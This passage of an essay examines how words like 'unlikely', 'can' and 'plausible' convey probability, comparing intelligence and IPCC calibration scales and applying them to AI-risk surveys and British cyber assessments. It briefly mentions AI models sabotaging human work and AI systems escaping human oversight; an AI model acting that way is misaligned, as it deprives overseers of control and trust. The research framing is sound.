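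The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, recommends negative terms such as "unlikely" for low-probability outcomes. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared these terms with positive ones like "a small probability" in eight experiments with 4,150 participants. Participants thought there was less scientific consensus behind outcomes described in negative terms.

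Some readers apparently take "unlikely" to mean that scientists disagree, which confuses likelihood with confidence. Likelihood is how probable an outcome is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgement is. Climate scientists can agree, on excellent evidence, that an outcome has a 10% chance, and call it "unlikely" for that reason. People who have studied the risk of AI extinction do disagree about it, but readers can't infer that from the word "unlikely".

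### "Can" and "could"

People often warn about AI with "can" or "could", which don't specify how probable an outcome is. In *Can > Will* (2013), Teigen and Filkuková showed people how much a product varied and asked them to write natural sentences about it. If a brand of laptop battery lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that it *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5, the maximum, which few batteries reached. Yet people who read that something "can" happen thought it was probable.

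The same thing happens with climate forecasts. Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018) ran five experiments for *It can become 5 °C warmer*, in which people looked at projections of warming and sea-level rise and used "can" for the highest values, however probable they were. The results were similar for "could", "may" and "possible", and held in both Norwegian and English. In *How much will the sea level rise?*, Juanchich and Sirota cite earlier work in which speakers called an outcome "possible" when it had occurred in 10% of cases, although listeners take the word to mean about 50%. In their own four experiments, 59% of verbal predictions concerned extreme outcomes. How strongly participants believed in climate change did not predict this preference, so choosing the worst case does not show that a speaker is alarmist.

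Speakers may mean "at least" when they say how long a battery lasts. That would explain why they say a battery "will last 1.5 hours", since every battery lasts at least that long. But it wouldn't explain why they say "can last 3.5 hours". If 3.5 hours is the maximum, the batteries that last at least 3.5 hours are the same few that last exactly that long.

A speaker who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1% can truthfully say that AI could cause it, but the median reading of "could happen" in CAPphrase was 40%. Readers may be especially likely to overestimate the probability a speaker has in mind when the statement is a warning. In Filkukova and Teigen's *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, people judged side effects that "can" happen to be more frequent than benefits that "can" happen.

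### How two readers might take one sentence about extinction

None of these experiments used statements about AI, so applying their results to such statements is an inference. Suppose two readers, Carla and Dev, would both take "unlikely" to mean 20% if they saw the word alone, and they then read "AI is unlikely to cause human extinction". Carla picks a lower number because humanity has never gone extinct before. Dev suspects that anyone writing about the end of humanity would soften the message, so he picks a higher one, perhaps 30%. They now attribute different forecasts to the same author, although neither has used any belief about AI.

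How far Carla's number falls depends on how she combines the word with the base rate. Suppose she puts the base rate at 0.01% and gives it the same weight as the word. An ordinary average gives

(20% + 0.01%) / 2 ≈ 10%.

She might instead think in ratios, so that going from 1% to 0.1% feels about as large a step as going from 10% to 1%. She would then average the odds, p/(1 − p), by multiplying them and taking the square root. Odds of 0.25 for the word and about 0.0001 for the base rate give √(0.25 × 0.0001) = 0.005, or a probability of about 0.5%. Carla could therefore get 10% or 0.5% from the same two numbers. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found that answers looked like "some kind of average", which could mean either method. Their results also suggest that she would give the base rate much less than equal weight, because "unlikely" describes a low probability.

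A reader's choice of base rate may depend on their views about AI. One reader might count the times technology has wiped out humanity and find none. Another might count the species that died out after a more capable one arrived and find many. Whether the second comparison is fair depends on what AI systems will be like, so these readers would disagree about AI, even though their disagreement appeared to be about a word.

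Dev's adjustment is uncertain too, because Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested only "possibly" and expected some words to be less suited to tact than others. "Unlikely" might simply reassure him by drawing attention to humanity's survival.

There is better reason to think that readers will overestimate the probability a sceptic has in mind. Juanchich and Sirota describe an experiment in which people completed the sentence "It is unlikely that the battery will last ... hours" with a duration that no battery in the sample had reached, then gave that outcome a 20% chance. A sceptic might likewise call extinction "unlikely" while thinking it almost impossible, and readers might take the word to mean a 20% chance. Wallsten and Budescu also report two studies in which people who received verbal forecasts gave numbers closer to 50% than the forecasters had intended, which means a higher number for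 a word such as "unlikely".

Context still has some influence when forecasts are given as numbers. In Windschitl and Weber's *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, people read experts' numerical forecasts, and how certain the events felt to them still varied with the context. Patt and Schrag describe another experiment in which people learned the probability of catching malaria on a trip and later recalled it. Those told about a trip to Calcutta remembered a higher number than those told about a trip to Honolulu. Still, two people who have just read "10%" can quote the same forecast even if it worries one of them more.

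### Why speakers keep using these words

People tend to prefer words when they give a forecast and numbers when they receive one. In a 1993 survey of 442 students that Wallsten and Budescu summarise, 65% preferred to express uncertainty to others in words, but 70% preferred others to give them numbers. Thirty-five percent held both preferences, and almost nobody preferred to give numbers and receive words.

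Newer research finds that the preference for giving words depends on the situation. Dhami and Mandel report, for example, that doctors prefer words less strongly when describing a drug's more severe side effects. They conclude that both speakers and listeners want numbers for important decisions. The students in the 1993 survey also gave reasons to use numbers, such as solid evidence or an important occasion. These two reasons conflict in the case of AI catastrophe, because the subject is extremely important but the evidence is thin.

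Someone with only a rough feeling about AI risk may think that "12%" would misrepresent their view. Words suit such judgements, but so does a numerical range, and Wallsten and Budescu point out that a range also shows how imprecise the judgement is. Readers can see how wide "5% to 30%" is, but not how much "unlikely" is meant to cover. Words also don't seem to make people think better. Rapoport and colleagues had the same people revise their opinions in words in one session and in numbers in another, and the quality of their judgements was about the same.

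Using words instead of numbers also helps people avoid embarrassment. A researcher whose friends build AI systems may find it easier to tell them "there are some risks" than "I think there is a 20% chance that your work ends in disaster". An analyst who wrote "serious possibility" can reinterpret the forecast later, saying after an attack that the report warned of it or, if no attack comes, that it was only ever a possibility.

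When a forecast turns out wrong, the credibility a forecaster loses depends partly on whether the wording points toward the event happening or not happening. In work that Dhami and Mandel review, forecasters who had given an event "a small chance" lost less credibility when it happened than those who had called it "doubtful". Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, compared words with numbers in two experiments. For low-probability forecasts, numbers preserved more credibility when the forecast turned out wrong, and words did better when it turned out right. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference. A forecaster protecting a reputation would therefore do better to have said there was "a small chance" of an AI disaster if one happens, and to have called it "unlikely" if none does.

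Vagueness may benefit a group. Erev, Wallsten and Neal argued that people who interpret a vague forecast differently will act differently, which makes it more likely that at least some of them will succeed, and their 1991 experiment supported the idea. Vagueness could therefore be useful when many researchers are choosing which AI risks to work on, but less so when governments have to make one decision together, such as whether to sign a treaty limiting AI development.

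## Official scales that tie words to numbers

Calibrated language is a fixed list of probability words to which an organisation has assigned numerical ranges. A reader who knows the list doesn't have to guess what a writer means by "unlikely". US and British intelligence agencies, NATO and the IPCC all have such lists. But these organisations assign different ranges to the same words, and many readers don't apply the ranges unless the numbers appear in the sentence.

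### Kent's table

Kent and Foster began with eleven words and phrases that seemed to convey different degrees of probability, and attached odds to each. They soon saw that this was a mistake, because their information about foreign governments was too inexact for such fine distinctions, and a word would not convey exact odds to the reader even when an analyst could work them out. On their second attempt they started from the numbers and used only five grades between impossibility and certainty. The table shows the figures and margins that Kent published, with the ranges they imply.

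| Phrase | Probability | Margin | Implied range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points | 2–12% |

The ranges leave gaps, so an analyst who thought an event had a 15% chance would have had no phrase for it. Kent also accepted synonyms, including "likely" for "probable" and "unlikely" for "probably not". He gave the example of a forecast that Fidel Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane before November 1965, which he said meant there was around a 25% chance that Castro would try.

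Kent and Foster left "possible" out of the table. They wanted to reserve it for important events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned adjectives in front of it. "Serious possibility" broke this rule, because "serious" suggested some estimate of the odds and "possibility" was meant to give none.

Under these rules, the Board could not have agreed so easily in 1951. Kent's own 65% would have required "probable", and the colleague who had 20% in mind would have needed "probably not". They would have had to argue about Yugoslavia before agreeing on the wording. A scale can therefore reveal hidden disagreement among the writers of a forecast, even if readers never consult the scale.

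### Poets and mathematicians

The table never became official in Kent's time. Some colleagues pinned copies to their office walls and wanted to print the table inside the back cover of every estimate. Others ignored it, laughed at it or attacked the idea. After Foster left, Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary and settled for pestering his associates, which he called a "guerrilla strategy".

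Kent called his firmest opponents the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians". The poets believed that writing about uncertain human affairs could convey only a general sense. One of them accused Kent of using artificial definitions to give language "a bogus precision". They also wanted to keep handy conversational phrases such as "may well".

Kent's reply concerned a sentence saying that Khrushchev "may well" have had something in the back of his mind. Deleting "well" would remove a hint that the odds are fairly high. But the writer lacked the evidence to say "probably" and used "may well" to suggest it anyway, which Kent called fudging. The poets challenged him in response to write something that fudged nothing.

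The poets' better argument was that many readers are poets too, so a writer can choose a word with great care and still fail to get its precise meaning across. Kent admitted that this was true, though he deplored it. Experiments half a century later supported the argument.

The mathematicians had trouble agreeing among themselves. Photo-interpreters, who identified objects in aerial photographs, used "possible" roughly where Kent would have written "probable", and "probable" where he would have written "almost certain". Another project sorted military units by how certain their existence was and called the top group "firm", meaning 90–95% certain. Each group had defined its terms, but a policymaker who read reports from several groups could easily apply the wrong definitions.

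Combining terms caused a further problem. "We believe" and "likely" each stood for about 75% on Kent's scale, so someone who took "we believe it likely" literally might multiply them and get 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 56%. Kent thought that writers almost never intended this and added "we believe" out of modesty, so he would have counted only "likely". The scale was also hard to enforce on senior officials. Kent wondered who would tell the Director of Central Intelligence that a revision he had just written was not permissible.

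### Four scales compared

Intelligence agencies later adopted the kind of list that Kent had given up on. The US version is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Technical amendments since 2015 have dealt with matters such as staff training and have not changed the scale. British analysts use the "probability yardstick" of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the office that sets their professional standards. NATO has a shorter scale in its intelligence doctrine. The IPCC column below gives the scale from its fifth and sixth assessments.

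| US (ICD 203) | British yardstick | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | – | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Highly likely: over 90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| **Likely: 55–80%** | **Likely: 55–75%** | **Likely: 60–90%** | **Likely: 66–100%** |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | Even chance: 40–60% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
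| **Unlikely: 20–45%** | **Unlikely: 25–35%** | **Unlikely: 10–40%** | **Unlikely: 0–33%** |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Highly unlikely: under 10% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% | – | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

"Unlikely" covers a different range on each scale. A 15% chance is "unlikely" for NATO and the IPCC, but a US analyst would call it "very unlikely" and a British one "highly unlikely". At 42%, the US analyst would write "unlikely", the British analyst "a realistic possibility", and an IPCC author "about as likely as not". A reader who saw these three phrases together would probably think the writers disagreed, even though their estimates were the same.

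Britain is a member of NATO, but the British and NATO scales define "highly likely" differently, which could mislead people who work with both. The British range ends at 90%, where the NATO range begins, so an 85% chance is "highly likely" in a British report but only "likely" in a NATO one.

The British yardstick, like Kent's table, has gaps between its ranges. An analyst who thinks an event has a 22% chance must round up to "unlikely" or down to "highly unlikely". The US ranges touch, so a chance of exactly 20% falls in two of them.

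ODNI provides a second set of terms for the same seven ranges, running from "remote" to "nearly certain". It strongly encourages analysts not to mix the two sets, and those who do must add a disclaimer that the matching terms mean the same thing. Without the disclaimer, a reader might mistake a change from "unlikely" to "improbable" for a change in the forecast. Under the directive, analysts should also reduce ambiguity about the timing and nature of an outcome, which are the other two parts of a complete forecast.

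### How IPCC authors choose their terms

The IPCC asks its authors to judge confidence separately from likelihood. Its confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, none with a number attached. Under its 2010 guidance note, an author team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates the agreement within it as low, medium or high. There is no formula for combining the two ratings, so the team uses its expert judgement to choose a confidence level. Robust evidence with high agreement justifies the most confidence.

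The team adds a likelihood term only if it can express the uncertainty as a probability, for example from statistics, climate models or a structured survey of experts. If the evidence is overwhelming, the team can state a fact without qualifiers. The sixth assessment did this when it called human warming of the climate "unequivocal".

Under these rules, an author team assessing the risk of human extinction from AI might never give a likelihood term. If the evidence is thin and experts disagree, the team could report only "low confidence". That would be honest about the evidence, but readers would not learn whether the team had 0.1% or 20% in mind.

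The IPCC's likelihood ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely" means a probability of 66–100%, so everything that is "very likely" (90–100%) is also "likely". This is useful when authors know that a probability is at least two in three but not how much higher it is. For example, the sixth assessment report gives a "likely" range of 2.5 to 4°C and a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C for climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The wider range gets the stronger term because the true value has a greater chance of falling inside it.

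People usually assume that a speaker who could have made a stronger claim would have made it. If a colleague says that some of the guests have arrived, most listeners will conclude that others have not. Readers of an IPCC report may likewise conclude that an outcome described as "likely" is not "very likely", and so read "likely" as 66–90% instead of the official 66–100%. They may also misread "unlikely", which means 0–33%, because they assume the writers would have used a stronger term for a chance as small as one in a million.

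The two organisations also treat confidence differently. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. IPCC reports often combine them, as in "likely (high confidence)". In a 2022 survey by Kause and colleagues, scientists who had written IPCC reports gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". Their ranges only partly matched the official ones, and were wider when they read the terms in IPCC sentences than when they read them alone.

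Widening a term's range when the evidence is weaker is sensible, but the official ranges do not change with the confidence level. If the range depends on the confidence level beside the term, a reader cannot simply look the term up. Kause and colleagues also found that physical scientists knew the guidance better than other authors and followed it more often, so the same word may mean slightly different things in different parts of an assessment.

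The guidance note addresses the problem Kent found on his Board. It warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that each team member write down their own assessment before the group discussion. A team that does this will know whether it agrees on a probability or just on a word. But the published report normally gives only the team's final term, so readers can't tell how far apart the members' first assessments were.

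### Whether readers follow the scales

An organisation usually publishes its scale in a separate table and expects readers to look up the terms. The first large test of the IPCC's scale suggested that a table was not enough. In 2009, Budescu and colleagues gave 223 people sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities its authors had in mind. Their answers differed substantially from the official ranges, even among those who had the table.

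In 2014, Budescu and colleagues reported a much larger study, with 25 samples in 24 countries. Participants read eight IPCC sentences containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". One group could click on a link to the table, but opened it only about one time in eight. The other group saw the numerical range in brackets after each term. About 27% of interpretations in the first group were consistent with the guidelines, compared with 40% in the second.

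In both studies, answers clustered too close to 50%. Carelessness may explain some of this. The correct range for "very unlikely" ends at 10%, so a person who answers at random will nearly always give a number that is too high, or too low for "very likely". But carelessness would not explain why the brackets helped, unless they also made people pay attention.

*Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with the US scale. The researchers showed 924 people, just over half of them from Australia, eight statements from American intelligence reports, including a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. They randomly assigned each person to one of four formats: a link to the table, a box with the range that appeared when the cursor moved over the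 term, the range in brackets, or no numbers.

For each statement, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability that they thought the authors intended. The researchers then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one:

overlap = (width shared by both ranges) / (width from the lowest bound to the highest) × 100%.

A reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% when the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap score was about 53%. If two ranges did not overlap, the score was negative, and it fell further as the gap between them grew.

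| Format | Average overlap with the US range | Best estimates inside the US range |
|---|---|---|
| No numbers | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Box on moving the cursor | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. Just under half of the people with the link used it, and those who did opened the table for an average of two statements out of eight. Similarly, 46% of the people with the pop-up box used it, though they consulted it more often. When Wintle and colleagues counted only people who had used the link or the box at least once, average overlap rose to 44% for the link and 49% for the box. Both figures were still well below the average for the whole group with brackets, even though people who chose to look may have been more careful readers to begin with.

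The overlap scores somewhat understate how well readers did. If a participant saw "likely (55–80%)" and answered 60–75%, the answer was consistent with the statement but scored only 60% overlap. The best estimates are a fairer test because they don't penalise people for giving a narrower range. Even so, 18% of the best estimates fell outside the range that the participant had just read. Some people were probably careless, and others may have thought that the authors meant something else.

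Readers did much better with the US scale than with the IPCC's, even without help. This may be partly because Wintle and colleagues recruited volunteers who had already signed up to hear about a research project. Also, the US ranges do not overlap, and the US "very likely" starts at 80%, which is probably closer to everyday use than the IPCC's 90%. In a separate study of the IPCC's terms, Budescu and colleagues found average best estimates of 44% for "unlikely" and 54% for "likely", only 10 points apart. The corresponding averages for the US statements were 29% and 73%.

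That separate study also gives reason to doubt that tables help. Best estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges 21% of the time for people with no guidelines, 19% for people with a table and 30% for people with brackets.

The way an organisation writes a range also affects how people interpret the word. Wintle and colleagues cite work by Harris and colleagues, in which people took "likely" and "unlikely" to mean more extreme probabilities when they saw both ends of the range, as in "66–100%", than when they saw only "> 66%". A reader who sees one bound may take it as the number the writer had in mind. Showing both bounds also makes clear that "likely" can extend to certainty.

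An organisation could instead fit its scale to its readers. Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people what each of the seven US terms meant to them outside any report. They set the boundary between neighbouring terms at the probability people were equally likely to associate with either one. People's interpretations matched the official range well for "roughly even chance" but less well for "likely" and "unlikely". A scale built this way should need less explaining, but it would still be based on an average reader. People also take the most extreme terms to mean less extreme probabilities than those in the official scale, so an agency that needs a term for risks below 1% will not find one in ordinary usage.

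If readers can get the probability from the numbers, the words may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin tested this in 2021 by giving 1,202 people probabilities in words, in numbers or in both. Numbers worked better than words alone, and adding words to the numbers didn't improve the results further. Mandel and Irwin concluded that scales of this kind are ineffective for communicating probabilities, and they questioned the advice to combine words with numbers.

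This is strong evidence against relying on words and a table to inform readers, but scales may still help writers. Analysts choosing between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" must decide whether the chance is above or below 20%. Their organisation can later check whether about the right share of "unlikely" events happened, which would be impossible if each analyst used their own definition. None of these experiments measured such benefits, though the 2022 survey of IPCC authors suggests that writers don't fully absorb their own scale.

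Organisations sometimes resist numbers because they look like the result of a calculation. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that dealt with this between 2004 and 2011 by keeping its verbal terms and adding a figure out of ten, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Its analysts disliked using numbers at first, especially percentages, but got used to them. According to Barnes, who ran the trial, the figures also drew more attention to the judgements. This is an insider's account of one unit, so it shows only that the practice can work.

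### What a scale hides even when everyone follows it

Even if every writer and reader has memorised a scale, its ranges will hide some real disagreements and its boundaries will create some merely verbal ones. On the US scale, two analysts who put an event at 21% and 44% will both write "unlikely", although one thinks it about twice as probable as the other. Analysts who put it at 19% and 21% nearly agree but will use different terms.

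Using more, narrower ranges would reduce the first problem. Wintle and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters can usefully distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, but people tend to produce only five or six verbal terms. They suggest that readers might struggle to tell more than seven terms apart. Kent had the same difficulty with his eleven phrases. Numbers avoid this difficulty because people can distinguish 12% from 17% without learning a new word.

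The ranges cause the most trouble at the bottom of the scale, where AI extinction forecasts often lie. The British "remote chance" covers everything from just above zero to about 5%. It would apply both to a 1% chance of human extinction, which is about 80 million expected deaths, and to a one-in-a-million chance, which is about 8,000. NATO's lowest range is even wider. The IPCC's is narrower, but "exceptionally unlikely" would still cover both 0.9% and one in a million. The US scale has no term for chances below 1%, so an analyst would presumably have to use its lowest term, "almost no chance".

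Under the British yardstick, the typical sceptic and the typical concerned participant in Rosenberg's study would at least use different terms. The sceptic's 0.12% is a "remote chance" and the concerned participant's 20% is "highly unlikely". A reader who knew the yardstick would see a difference, but not that it was more than a hundredfold, and a reader who didn't know it might think the two phrases meant much the same. A forecast of 4%, more than thirty times the sceptic's, would also be a "remote chance". Under the IPCC's scale, both participants could truthfully say "unlikely".

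Some people have proposed a standard scale for AI safety. It would need several terms below 1% to show differences between forecasts in that range. Writers would also have to state the event and the date, because a scale defines neither.

### The British assessments of AI and cyber attacks

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, uses the yardstick in published forecasts about AI, including *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). At the start of that report, the NCSC explains that it applies the yardstick to every assessment, judgement or prediction, so a reader can replace the yardstick's words with numbers.

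| Forecast to 2027 | NCSC's term | What the term means |
|---|---|---|
| Universal access to AI for cyber defence | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag or do not change | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Criminals use AI more | Highly likely | 80–90% |
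| AI tools make attackers better at exploiting known flaws | Almost certainly | 95–100% |

Of these forecasts, readers are most likely to underestimate the one about automated attacks. Company directors might take "unlikely" to mean that they could deal with the danger later. On the yardstick, it meant about a 30% chance that, in less than three years, technology would let attackers run advanced operations without skilled people. The assessment's next sentence obscured that chance by stating without qualification that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

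Readers can also use the yardstick to check whether the forecasts fit together. The NCSC thought that there was only a remote chance of universal access to AI for defence, and inferred that there would "almost certainly" be a divide between well-protected and vulnerable systems. The two terms match, because a remote chance is at most 5% and "almost certainly" means at least 95%. In its key judgements, the NCSC linked this divide to a growing need for "cyber security at scale", but in a later heading it called AI only "likely" (55–75%) to make such security increasingly important. The NCSC may have meant two slightly different claims, or it may have used "likely" in its everyday sense.

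Everyday uses of a scale's words are hard to keep out of official reports. The summary of the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of its latest annual review, says that AI is "unlikely" to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally. On the yardstick, that means a 25–35% chance that AI will fundamentally change what hostile states and criminals want. The NCSC may believe that, but it seems more probable that the writer meant a much smaller chance. When an organisation gives an ordinary word an official meaning, readers have to work out which meaning applies each time they see it.

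The NCSC followed its 2025 forecasts with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which extends the outlook to 2028, and then with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. In its annual review, published on 3 November 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028 (reported in Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). On the yardstick, "highly likely" means an 80–90% chance.

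News coverage often changed the term. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, kept "highly likely" in the text, but the article's search title had "likely", which would mean 55–75% on the yardstick. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), an Associated Press story, had "will likely face" in its first sentence and "will face" in its headline. The story also broadened the event from a ransomware attack to AI cyberattacks in general, which are at least as probable. Free Press Journal's *UK Warns Of AI-Powered Cyberattacks On Critical Infrastructure By 2028* used "could", which is not on the yardstick.

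The NCSC shares the blame with the journalists, because its own press release, *Cyber chief*, had the headline "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years", with no probability word. Someone who saw only headlines could have read the forecast as anything from a possibility to a certainty, although the analysts had chosen a term with a range just 10 points wide. If the NCSC had put "80–90%" in its headline, reporters would have had a figure to copy. They can still leave out the rest of a forecast, as they did with the ten years in Hubinger's.

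## Agreement in words in surveys and statements about AI risk

The NCSC's analysts used words defined by a published scale, but most surveys and public statements about AI risk have no such scale. Researchers have said what they find "unlikely" or "plausible", what deserves "concern" and what should be a "priority", and in each case people with very different beliefs could have given the same answer.

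### "Unlikely" becomes a "dead end"

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of their field, along with a survey of the society's community. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of respondents to the AAAI survey thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches human abilities in all areas.

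Journalists stated this much more firmly. Live Science ran the headline *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, and Gizmodo ran *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*. Live Science also replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models, which are only one of those approaches.

A researcher who gives scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI can truthfully answer that it is "unlikely" to do so. At least a tenth of the people in Kucharski's quiz took "unlikely" to mean a probability of 30% or more. But few people would call scaling a dead end if they thought it had a 30% chance of producing AGI.

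The group's average belief could also be well above zero. Suppose the 76% had a 20% chance in mind on average, and the other 24% of respondents had 70% in mind. The average over everyone would be

0.76 × 20% + 0.24 × 70% ≈ 32%.

If the two groups instead meant 5% and 50%, the average would be about 16%. The survey result fits both cases. It also gives no time frame, so a respondent might have been thinking of the next five years or of all future time.

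It is also unclear how many people the 76% is based on. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took the survey, about a fifth of them students, and they could choose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, such as robots. If the response rate for the AGI question fell in the same range, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people, rather than of all 475, the figure used in the Live Science article.

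A survey can avoid much of this by printing a range next to each word. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did so in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked, for example, whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

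| Answer | Printed range | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 26% |
| Unlikely | 10–40% | 35% |
| Even chance | 40–60% | 20% |
| Likely | 60–90% | 15% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 5% |

A journalist could report that 61% of researchers thought this unlikely or very unlikely, which sounds much like the AAAI result. But each answer here had a numerical range, so a reader can work out limits for the average belief. The average would be about 25% if everyone meant the bottom of the range they chose, and about 47% if everyone meant the top. Researchers who chose the same answer may still disagree, but only within its range.

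### "Plausible", "could" and "very low"

In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences. In one item, which Grace and colleagues quote, respondents had to agree or disagree that it was "plausible" that, this century, decisions made by AI or machine-learning systems "could cause a catastrophe" at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. A writer could report from this either that more than a third of the researchers fear a disaster on the scale of nuclear war or that nearly two-thirds dismiss the idea.

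Whether someone agreed depended on how probable they thought the catastrophe was and on how probable they thought an event had to be to count as plausible. One respondent might call anything above 0.1% plausible, while another might require at least 10%. If the first put the catastrophe at 1% and the second at 5%, the first would agree and the second would disagree, although the second thought it five times as probable. So the 36% isn't the share of respondents whose estimates were above any particular probability.

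The AI Impacts survey of the same year suggests that some researchers would not call a catastrophe plausible even if they gave it a 10% chance. It asked about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 48% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If the language researchers held similar views, some of them must have given a catastrophe at least that chance and not called it plausible. The comparison is rough because the two surveys reached different people, and the AI Impacts question asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and set no deadline for the harm.

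The word "could" makes such answers even harder to interpret. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked respondents how likely it was that AGI "could pose an existential risk" at some point, probably after 2040. They split almost evenly, with 48% choosing "very" or "somewhat" likely and 47% choosing the unlikely side. But the question was about the chance that a risk could exist. A respondent who was 90% sure that AGI could pose a risk, and thought that the risk, if it existed, would amount to a 1% chance of extinction, would answer "very likely" while putting the chance of extinction from AGI at about 0.9%. A respondent who put that chance at 60% would give the same answer.

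Official assessments use the same vocabulary. More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. In the executive summary, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that by 2030 it is "plausible" that AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. One reader could give these three futures probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and another could give them 2%, 8% and 90%. Both could accept the sentence, since neither has ruled out any of the three, but they would probably want very different policies.

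The report has a chapter on loss of control, in which AI systems escape human oversight. The executive summary divides emerging risks into those already causing documented harm and those that "remain more uncertain but could be severe if they materialise". A loss of control severe enough to threaten humanity belongs in the second group because it has not happened. But "more uncertain" might mean that the probability is low, or that the evidence is weak and the probability could be high. Bengio and colleagues explain that governments initiated the report because a clear understanding of the risks would let institutions act "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". Institutions can't act in proportion to a risk's likelihood if they know only that it is "more uncertain" than others.

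Companies also describe risk in words when they assess their own systems. In a 2025 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models sabotaging human work and so contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not completely negligible. One reader might take that as one in a hundred, and another as one in a million. The difference matters more as companies release more models. If each of ten models independently carried a one-in-a-hundred risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. At one in a million each, it would be about one in 100,000.

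### Concern is not a probability

Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of their respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, from "no concern" to "extreme concern". Of these, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 73% did so for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. Every scenario got one of those two ratings from more than 30% of respondents.

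Grace and colleagues warn that a respondent might rate a scenario highly because it would be especially disastrous, because it is especially likely, or both, and that they can't separate these reasons using their data. The results therefore don't show which scenarios researchers expect to happen. Suppose a researcher rates scenarios by expected loss, and thinks false information is 95% likely to cause one unit of harm and an engineered virus is 1% likely to cause 95 units. The expected loss is 0.95 units in each case, so the researcher would give both scenarios the same rating.

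Two researchers can also give the same rating for different reasons. One of the scenarios was a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because people had set its goals wrongly. A researcher might call this a "substantial" concern because they think it has a 20% chance of happening and would kill thousands. Another might choose the same rating because they think it has a 0.1% chance but would kill everybody. The first might want better testing and emergency plans, while the second would care mostly about preventing a single irreversible failure.

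In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 answers into categories, and only 3% concerned existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. They conclude that researchers tend to view AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence, and they present the 3% as a corrective to the attention to long-term, speculative risks in AI safety.

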